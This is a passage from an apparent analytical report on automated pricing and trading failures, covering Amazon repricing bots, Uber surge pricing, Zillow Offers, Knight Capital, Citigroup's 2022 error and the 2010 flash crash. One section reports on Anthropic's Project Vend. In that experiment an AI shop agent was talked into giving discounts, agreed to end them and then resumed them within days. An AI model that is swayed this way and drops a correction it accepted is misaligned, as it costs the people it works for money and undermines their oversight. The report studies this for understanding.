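The speed of the collapse also makes a loop unlikely. Two bots using profnath's rule would need about 2,000 rounds to bring a £10 item down to 1p, which is more than one round every two seconds for an hour. Even if each bot undercut the other by 10%, they would need 33 rounds, far more than the few changes an hour that Rosenman described.

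Small retailers bore the losses. Judith Blackford, who owned the fancy dress company Kiddymania, told reporters that she had lost about £20,000 overnight and expected to be bankrupt by the end of January. The video game retailer Go2Games had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. Fortune (2014) reported that another seller complained that $15,000 of stock had gone within 40 minutes.

Estimates of the total scale are shaky. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) takes both its headline figure and its estimate of around 2,000 affected sellers from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. Practical Ecommerce refers only to thousands of items.

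One error could hurt many businesses at once because they all relied on the same service, much as a fleet of cars relies on the same software. The speed of Amazon's order system made the damage harder to undo. Retailers who packed their own orders could cancel them, but Amazon said it could not cancel orders it had already dispatched and charged for. It cancelled most of the others.

Shoppers noticed the error before many sellers did. ChannelX reproduces a tweet from that evening by a woman who had bought an incense holder she didn't need. One company was at its Christmas party, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*. RepricerExpress fixed the error by 8 p.m., but some sellers had already received hundreds of orders. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reported that RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, apologized and said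 Amazon would not penalize sellers for the error.

A later fault, known from two undated threads on Amazon's forum for UK sellers, started with bad data. Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf began one of the threads, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*. Sellers reported that Amazon's data feed had begun to show a delivery charge, often £4.49, on goods that Amazon delivered free. Their bots included delivery when comparing prices, so they subtracted the charge from the item's price. Customers then paid the reduced price and no delivery charge. One of the services involved was Repricer.com, formerly RepricerExpress.

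In the other thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, started by Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S, a retailer reports more than 300 sales of £6 items at 67p, losing £2 to £3 on each. Subtracting the false £4.49 charge from £6 leaves £1.51, so the charge alone doesn't seem to explain that price. The bot may also have been matching rivals whose prices had already fallen, which would make this partly a downward loop. The retailer blamed Amazon, but the threads contain only the sellers' side.

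### Surge pricing during the Sydney siege

Three days after the penny-price fault, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people rushed to leave the area. Uber's software raises fares automatically when ride requests exceed the supply of cars. Fares reportedly reached four times the usual level, according to CNN (2014). NDTV (2014) cited reports of a minimum charge of A$100, then about US$82.

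The software worked as Uber had designed it. Higher fares are supposed to attract more drivers and put off some passengers, a feedback loop that normally narrows the gap between supply and demand and allows fares to fall again. The software measured demand correctly but could not take the reason for it into account. A passenger facing a high fare on a rainy evening can wait or take a bus, but people near an armed siege needed to get away.

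Uber initially defended the higher fares as a way to bring more drivers to the area. The argument has some merit, because more cars could have helped more people leave. But surge pricing also meant offering drivers extra money to head toward a place that others were fleeing. Without figures on how many drivers responded, it's impossible to tell whether the higher fares sped up the evacuation or only made it more expensive.

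Uber soon changed its position. In *An Apology*, published on Uber's website, Curran (2014) says that surge pricing started automatically and that not stopping it immediately was "the wrong decision". Uber ultimately bore the cost by giving free rides out of the area and refunding the higher fares from earlier in the day, though Curran gives no total. The people who drew attention to the problem were mostly passengers and others complaining on Twitter.

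Uber had already agreed with US regulators to cap surge pricing during national emergencies, NDTV noted later that month, but the agreement did not cover Australia. Curran promised a global policy, but similar complaints followed the London Bridge attack in June 2017. Uber said it had suspended surge pricing as soon as it heard about the attack. Its London manager said this happened at around 10:50 p.m., nearly an hour after the attack began, according to Fortune (2017).

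City A.M.'s *Uber and Lyft U-turn following New York shooting surge charge* describes how fares surged again after a shooting on the New York subway in 2022, until Uber disabled surge pricing and offered refunds. The software could react immediately to a rush of passengers, but it seems a person still had to learn about the shooting and switch surge pricing off.

### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property-listings company, lost far more money than the sellers in any of the other cases. Its Zillow Offers program, which began in 2018, bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. To make an offer, the company had to forecast what a home would sell for months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", meaning it hoped to earn money from handling sales without betting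 on where prices would go.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. It also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying. Zillow had presumably already committed to many of those purchases, so it would keep losing money on its old forecasts even after recognizing they were wrong. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

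Shareholders bore most of the loss. Zillow also planned to cut a quarter of its staff, which numbered roughly 8,000 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The owners whom Zillow had overpaid for their homes benefited.

A bad estimate costs a company little if it only appears on a website, but Zillow's errors became expensive because it acted on its estimates thousands of times while expanding quickly. Zillow Offers' revenue in the third quarter of 2021 was more than six times what it had been a year earlier, so an error of the same percentage could cost the company much more.

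A company that buys homes based on forecasts can lose money even when the forecasts are right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and a model values one at $420,000 and the other at $380,000. If the company offers those amounts, the first owner is likely to accept and the second to refuse. The model's average error is zero, but the company would then have bought only the home it overpaid for. Zillow's figures don't show how much this effect contributed to its losses.

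Automation is only part of the explanation. Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad faced the same market and began to buy less during the summer, according to Bisnow. Their earlier slowdown suggests that prices could be forecast to some extent, although the housing economist Ali Wolf says in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". Zillow paused new purchases only in October, and at first blamed a shortage of labor. Its managers had much more time to intervene than Cruise's remote staff or the sellers on Amazon, because a home purchase normally takes weeks.

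### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran an experiment in which an LLM agent managed a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. This one, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system.

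The shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic published the losses only as a chart of the shop's value, but they were small compared with Zillow's.

Employees also talked the agent into issuing discount codes, which other customers then used to bargain down prices it had already quoted them. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Unlike the booksellers' bots, which had no check on their prices, this agent could respond to a correct explanation of its mistake and still repeat it.

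Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to research prices before quoting them. The shop rarely had a losing week after that. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. The company changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each one helped, but it counted the required price checks among the most effective.

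### How pricing failures become public

These cases came to light in different ways. Anthropic chose to publish the results of its experiment. Zillow, a listed company, had to explain its losses to investors. Uber's higher fares affected many people during an event already in the news. The fly book's price came to light only by chance, and if the spiral began at around $100, it had already run for about six weeks by then.

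US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but shops generally have no comparable duty to report wrong prices. Sellers may prefer not to publicize their mistakes, and customers who find a bargain have a reason to keep quiet until they have bought it. The thread about Amazon's false delivery charges drew 183 replies from sellers who described serious losses, yet the fault seems to have received little or no press coverage.

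Reporters also favor stories about absurd prices or popular goods. In August 2026, a pricing glitch at the Australian supermarket chain Coles went viral after shoppers found drinks at 80% off, and the chain's website and app crashed (Deccan Chronicle, *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch*, 2026). It isn't clear whether repricing software or an employee caused the glitch. A bot that charged 20% too much for an ordinary product would probably attract no attention, and customers couldn't easily tell this fault from software that keeps prices high while working as intended.

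## Trading software failures inside a single firm

A firm that disrupts a stock market usually has to answer to regulators, who may publish what they find, while a shop can keep a pricing error to itself. Regulators have described two large trading errors almost step by step. On August 1, 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital traded shares that nobody had ordered for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank's software sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader stopped it. The regulators' descriptions suggest that the software at both firms followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

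### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The failure occurred in a router, a program that sent each customer order to the exchanges as one or more smaller orders. The router ran on eight servers.

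The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop, but nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012, Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. To switch the new code on, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
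4. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked.
5. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". On seven servers, the flag started the new code. On the eighth, it started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

Only 212 customer orders went through the old code, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 per order and about 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

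Knight's router failed because it had lost a feedback loop. The counter was supposed to subtract each completed trade from the amount still to be traded until nothing was left. Another part of Knight's system recognized that the orders were full, but the information never reached the router. The error grew as fast as the router could trade, rather than compounding like the price of the fly book, which rose because of a feedback loop between the booksellers.

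Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders, meant for early trading, had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and employees generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

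When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. Because the account combined trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order with positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and under heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Knight also capped order prices, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.

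The technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Flagged orders that reached those servers then started Power Peg there too. The SEC does not say when this happened, so how much of the loss it caused cannot be determined.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

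### Citigroup in London, May 2, 2022

Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in the market, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, monitors whether they are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on the day of the error, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years before it.

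The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building the basket was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size. It contained 349 stocks from 13 countries.

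A software fault then hid the mistake. To confirm the size, the trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's total value. The price feed for that field was down, so the software used a price of minus 1 and the field showed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader could not override, but most were for soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without scrolling down. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. Because of the missing price data, its warning gave the basket's value only as "cannot be found". According to the PRA, this message was at the bottom of the list. A final confirmation window then showed a total of about $196 billion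 for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

Traders may have been used to clicking through these windows. After a minor incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had said the windows appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
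| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares on the exchanges | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks cancelled any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, but huge orders just below those limits could still pass. The trading algorithm limited the damage because it divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day.

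Another control suspended selling in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile, and it did not review the change until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. Another hard block stopped orders for more than 95% of the shares that normally changed hands in a day, but it covered only orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. The FCA found that either block would have stopped the entire basket had it applied.

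The people who were supposed to catch such errors did not intervene. Within seconds, the trading system produced an alert for each of the 284 orders it had accepted, all of which were above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that mainly handled outside clients' orders. That desk did not pass on the alerts. Its staff called other desks and searched newswires to find out why the market was falling, without realizing that their own bank was selling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later.

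The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after selling began. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% before recovering most of the loss, and that European shares temporarily lost €300 billion in value. Sinead Cruise (2022) reported in Reuters' *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* that Citigroup had confirmed its role. A source in the article said the error involved a Nasdaq index of Swedish companies, but the regulators later identified a much broader European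 index.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the London barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, announced a further fine of €12.975 million in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The German company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it, as Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) explains. At the exchange rates in Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, the three fines totalled about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss.

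### A software error and a typing error

The Citigroup error was easier to stop than the Knight one once someone noticed it. At Citigroup, the software carried out a trader's mistaken instruction, and the trader recognized the basket and could cancel it. Knight's software sent extra orders that nobody had placed, and the staff could not work out what was producing them.

Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into unwanted positions worth $6.65 billion. Citigroup's error was at its largest when the trader typed it in, and the bank's controls and slow selling algorithm then kept more than 99% of the basket off the market. Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. This counts as amplification because the typing error would have cost nothing if the software had not sold any of the basket.

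Citigroup also had a milder version of Knight's problem a year earlier, in which a change to one piece of code silently disabled a safeguard in another. In January 2021, its technology team switched off some redundant checks in an order router, and a bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months. In May, the router began producing about 600 orders a second for a single stock and generated more than a million before staff cancelled the original order. According to the PRA, the stock exchange discovered the problem, because the fault had also disabled the control that should have alerted Citigroup.

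### The regulators' lessons

The SEC warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". More than ten years later, the FCA used almost the same words about Citigroup. Both regulators concluded that firms need automatic limits that act before an order reaches the market. Knight's monitoring screen showed only trades that had already happened, and Citigroup relied too heavily on warnings that a trader could dismiss.

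The SEC pointed to two controls that Knight lacked. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and the other would have blocked new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. The SEC added that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server, and that a test in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer counted its trades. It also found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated the case, said firms should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

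The British regulators considered the lack of a limit on a basket's total value Citigroup's most important failing. They also criticized limits that were too high and a warning window that did not make traders stop and think. The PRA added that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following a mistaken order from the trader's screen to the exchange. Such a test could have shown what happened after a trader overrode a soft block.

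In both cases, the missing safeguard already existed elsewhere in the firm. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing new code, and Citigroup's New York desk had the limit that London lacked. Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London 11 days after the accident.

The regulators also found that both firms had responded inadequately to earlier warnings. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check broadly whether other systems could send mistaken orders. At Citigroup, an internal audit in August 2020 found that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. The PRA had also repeatedly criticized the bank's controls, though it acknowledged that by the end of May 2022 Citigroup had fixed most of the problems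 its internal reviewers had identified.

### What the enforcement notices leave out

Regulators write these documents to establish whether a firm broke the rules, not to explain why its employees acted as they did. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw lists questions that the SEC left unanswered, including what made the technician believe that all eight servers had the new code, whether employees had received similar emails before and trusted them, and why removing the new code seemed likely to help. Allspaw notes that engineers often return to the last working version when something fails after an update, so the decision looks much worse in hindsight than it would have at the time. The SEC also does not explain how Knight's staff finally stopped the orders.

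Allspaw attributes part of the problem to the lack of an independent body like the NTSB for electronic trading. He also objects that regulators tend to decide whether controls were "reasonably designed" only after seeing the result. A commenter on the post, JC, disagreed because the SEC had required limits at the gateway to the market before the accident. JC is right about the missing exposure limit, since almost any sensible threshold would have stopped Knight long before its positions reached billions of dollars. Allspaw's objection is more convincing about the unread emails and the failed repair, where staff had to interpret confusing information under pressure.

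No court tested either set of findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings against it, and Citigroup did not dispute those of the FCA, according to an FCA press release (2024). The British notices do not explain why nobody had extended New York's basket limit to London, or why the trader accepted a final total of $196 billion.

Enforcement cases, like any list of accidents, also show little about how common such weaknesses are. The London desk had operated for nine years without the limit used in New York when this error exposed the gap.

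The British regulators said that the fall in share prices coincided with Citigroup's sales, but they did not examine how much other firms' software contributed to it. John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the real problem was "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". Stops are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, so one firm's sales can set off sales by many others. This could explain why $1.4 billion of selling had such a large effect, but checking it would require the other firms' trading records.

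## The 2010 flash crash and later market breaks

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The trading records missing for the Citigroup episode are available for this crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, released joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash a single selling program caused.

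The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 at the time. The E-mini traded only on the electronic platform of CME Group's Chicago Mercantile Exchange. News about the whole stock market usually moves the E-mini first and individual shares shortly afterwards.

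### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Traders were nervous well before the crash, mainly because of bad economic news from Europe. According to the joint report, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m., and standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program whose only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or schedule. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but had then combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

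| Time (Eastern) | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
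| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The price is back near its level before the plunge. |

The high-frequency traders bought early on, but their software holds positions only briefly, so they soon wanted to sell. They sold many of the contracts to other high-frequency traders, who also wanted to sell, a pattern the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading, but as a group they added only about 200 contracts to their holdings.

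Meanwhile, other buyers had withdrawn. At 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy amounted to less than 1% of the morning's level. They would have lasted less than a third of a second at the trading pace of the previous 15 seconds.

The pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic, which detects chains of automatic stop orders and pauses trading if they would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return, and the timing is consistent with that. But with only one pause as evidence, nobody can say whether prices that low would have attracted buyers a few seconds later anyway.

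### Why busier trading sped up the sales

Tying sales to volume is meant to keep a large order from overwhelming a quiet market. It fails if volume is high because the same contracts are changing hands more often, rather than because many people want to buy and hold.

Suppose that 10,000 contracts trade each minute when the program starts. High-frequency traders buy what it sells and trade the contracts among themselves, and total volume doubles every minute, although no additional long-term buyer has arrived:

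| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells | Sold so far | Sold so far if volume had stayed at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 7,200 | 13,500 | 3,600 |

After four minutes, the program has sold almost four times as much as it would have in a steady market, but buyers who might hold the contracts have had no extra time to enter the market.

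Whether such a loop can keep itself going depends on how much trading each sale sets off. A simple model is:

S(t+1) = 0.09 × (B + k × S(t))

Here S(t) is the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, B is the trading volume without the program, and k is the number of trades that result from each contract it sells, including the sale itself. The gain is 0.09 × k, so sales grow without limit only if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades. With k at 5, the gain is 0.45, and sales level off at about 1.8 times what they would be if the program responded only to B.

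Nobody has measured k for May 6, but the effect of volume on the program's speed is easy to estimate. Kirilenko and colleagues report that about 99 contracts a second traded on the three preceding days. At that rate, 9% of volume is about 530 contracts a minute, and the order would have taken about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Even at twice the usual volume, it would have taken 70 minutes. For the program to finish in 20 minutes while making up less than 9% of trading, as CME Group says it did, total volume had to exceed 830,000 contracts, about seven times the usual amount for that period.

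Some of that extra volume would have occurred without the program, because frightened investors were trading more that afternoon, but the program could not separate this volume from the volume it had caused.

### Shares for a penny

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same or nearly the same thing where it is more expensive. As the E-mini dropped, arbitrageurs bought it and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the index and trades like a share. Arbitrage is normally useful because it lets a seller in one market reach buyers in another, but on May 6 the arbitrageurs' sales also pushed down share prices.

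Many share-trading firms used software that automatically stopped trading after unusually large price moves. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover.

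At that point some orders were matched with stub quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at prices so extreme that nobody expects a trade. Market makers in shares had a duty to keep offering to buy and sell, and a bid of one cent met this duty. A customer's order to sell at any available price could therefore go through at one cent, as happened with shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000. Traders in the E-mini market had no such duty, so they could stop trading.

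Many of the sellers were small investors whose stop orders had triggered automatically. They had presumably placed the orders to limit their losses, but a stop order of this kind guarantees a sale at whatever price is available.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The joint report found that over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% away, a threshold they chose after the event. An investor who had sold at half price therefore had to bear the loss, while one who had sold at a penny got the shares back. CME Group asked regulators for uniform standards, set in advance, and for an end to stub quotes.

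### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues first identified the intermediaries, the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers, by searching more than 15,000 unlabeled accounts for those that traded often but held little. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of what it had traded, and it had to stay close to that position from minute to minute. They labeled the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers".

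The sorting used only data from the earlier days, so traders who behaved unusually on May 6 stayed in their groups. Including May 6 could have hidden the change the method was meant to find.

| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number active per day, May 3 to 5 | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, May 3 to 5 | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, May 6 | 28.6% | 9.0% |
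| Largest net position on any of the four days | About 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |

The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so the intermediaries could take on less than a fifth of the difference. Traders the economists call opportunistic took most of it. Many were probably arbitrageurs, who could buy more futures because they were selling shares at the same time.

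The gap is close to the roughly 35,000 contracts that the program sold before the pause, so subtracting those sales leaves long-term buying and selling nearly balanced. Without the program, though, other investors would also have traded differently, because the falling price attracted some buyers and drove others to sell.

The economists then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. While prices were falling, this relationship was about the same as on the previous three days for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed for the Market Makers. The Market Makers kept what they had bought until after the pause, whereas the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before it, as prices dropped sharply.

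The fastest traders may still share some blame, because their normal behavior did little to cushion falling prices. On ordinary days, they did about 34% of the selling to standing offers to buy. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best of those offers ran out and the price dropped a step, then fell to 15% just afterwards. They were quick to use up the last of the best offers, and they did much the same on May 6. Software that sells just before each small price drop can add to a large one without changing its behavior.

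The comparison also has limited power to detect a change. The fall lasted about 13 minutes, and averaging could easily hide a few seconds of unusual selling. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusions about cause from the comparison, since prices affect what traders hold and trading in turn affects prices. Their study also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of their description on an early draft of the study.

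### The exchange's objection

CME Group replied to the joint report the day after its release. It argued that the mutual fund company's order was legitimate, that the company had sold in small amounts, and that other traders could not have known the total. It also cited figures to show that the order was too small to explain the crash.

The first is that 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million. This is a poor comparison because volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, while the price depends on whether somebody is willing to keep it. The order was about 12 times the 6,000 contracts that the intermediaries would hold.

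CME Group's figure for the steepest part of the fall is harder to dismiss. In the last three and a half minutes before the low, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales, so other traders must have done nearly all the selling. The program's share may have been small partly because it based its selling on the previous minute's volume, so when trading accelerated, it lagged behind and its share dropped below 9%. Its share at the end would be small whether it had started a chain of selling that others continued or the others had been selling for their own reasons, so the figure doesn't show which happened.

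The exchange also pointed out that the company sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The joint report's figures support this. The program sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts in the 13 and a half minutes before the pause. After the pause, it sold about 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price rose.

Heavy selling by this program was therefore not enough to bring the market down. The same rule that was dangerous when buyers had nearly disappeared did no harm once they had returned. This fits the regulators' description of a large order arriving in a market that was already losing liquidity. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, similarly says in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", but also that the markets "went into shock" when the program began to sell.

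The joint report placed the start of the crash on CME Group's exchange, so CME Group had an interest in the outcome. Its figures nevertheless agree with the regulators' wherever they overlap. The two disagree about whether a rule based on volume adapts to liquidity. CME Group says the order was designed to do so, whereas the joint report warns that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity. The regulators have the better case, because volume peaked when almost no buyers were left.

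Sources disagree about how the program sold. The market data company Nanex argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it could hardly have pushed the price down directly. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), who studied the program's trading, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

### Broken links between markets

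In *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, the same two economists propose another reason why a large but not unprecedented order did so much damage. Traders can make much the same investment in several markets, for example by buying the E-mini in Chicago or SPY on a number of stock exchanges. As long as arbitrage connects these markets, a seller in Chicago can in effect sell to buyers in all of them. If arbitrage stops, only the local buyers are left, and the same order moves the price much further.

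INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the business school INSEAD, summarizes Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence. Just before the crash, prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues, and the shares in which this happened first were also the first to crash. The theory predicts this order, but the order does not prove that broken arbitrage caused the falls, because a wave of selling or a delay in price data could have caused both the price mismatches and the falls. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

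Their account seems to conflict with the finding that opportunistic traders, probably arbitrageurs, absorbed most of the selling in the E-mini. Both can be right if arbitrage worked for the first several minutes and failed near the end. Checking this would require matching each trader's futures and share accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues used records that cover only the E-mini, and prices from different venues show that a gap opened but not which traders had stopped closing it.

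Fragmentation may also explain some of the penny prices. In their survey of other research, Kirilenko and colleagues note that the funds that fell to stub quotes tended to trade on many venues. They also cite David Easley and colleagues, who found unusually one-sided trading in the E-mini for hours before the crash. That supports the view that the market was fragile before 2:32, but not that it would have collapsed by itself.

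### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, at the request of the United States. According to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*, the CFTC accused him of contributing to the crash. The joint report had not mentioned him.

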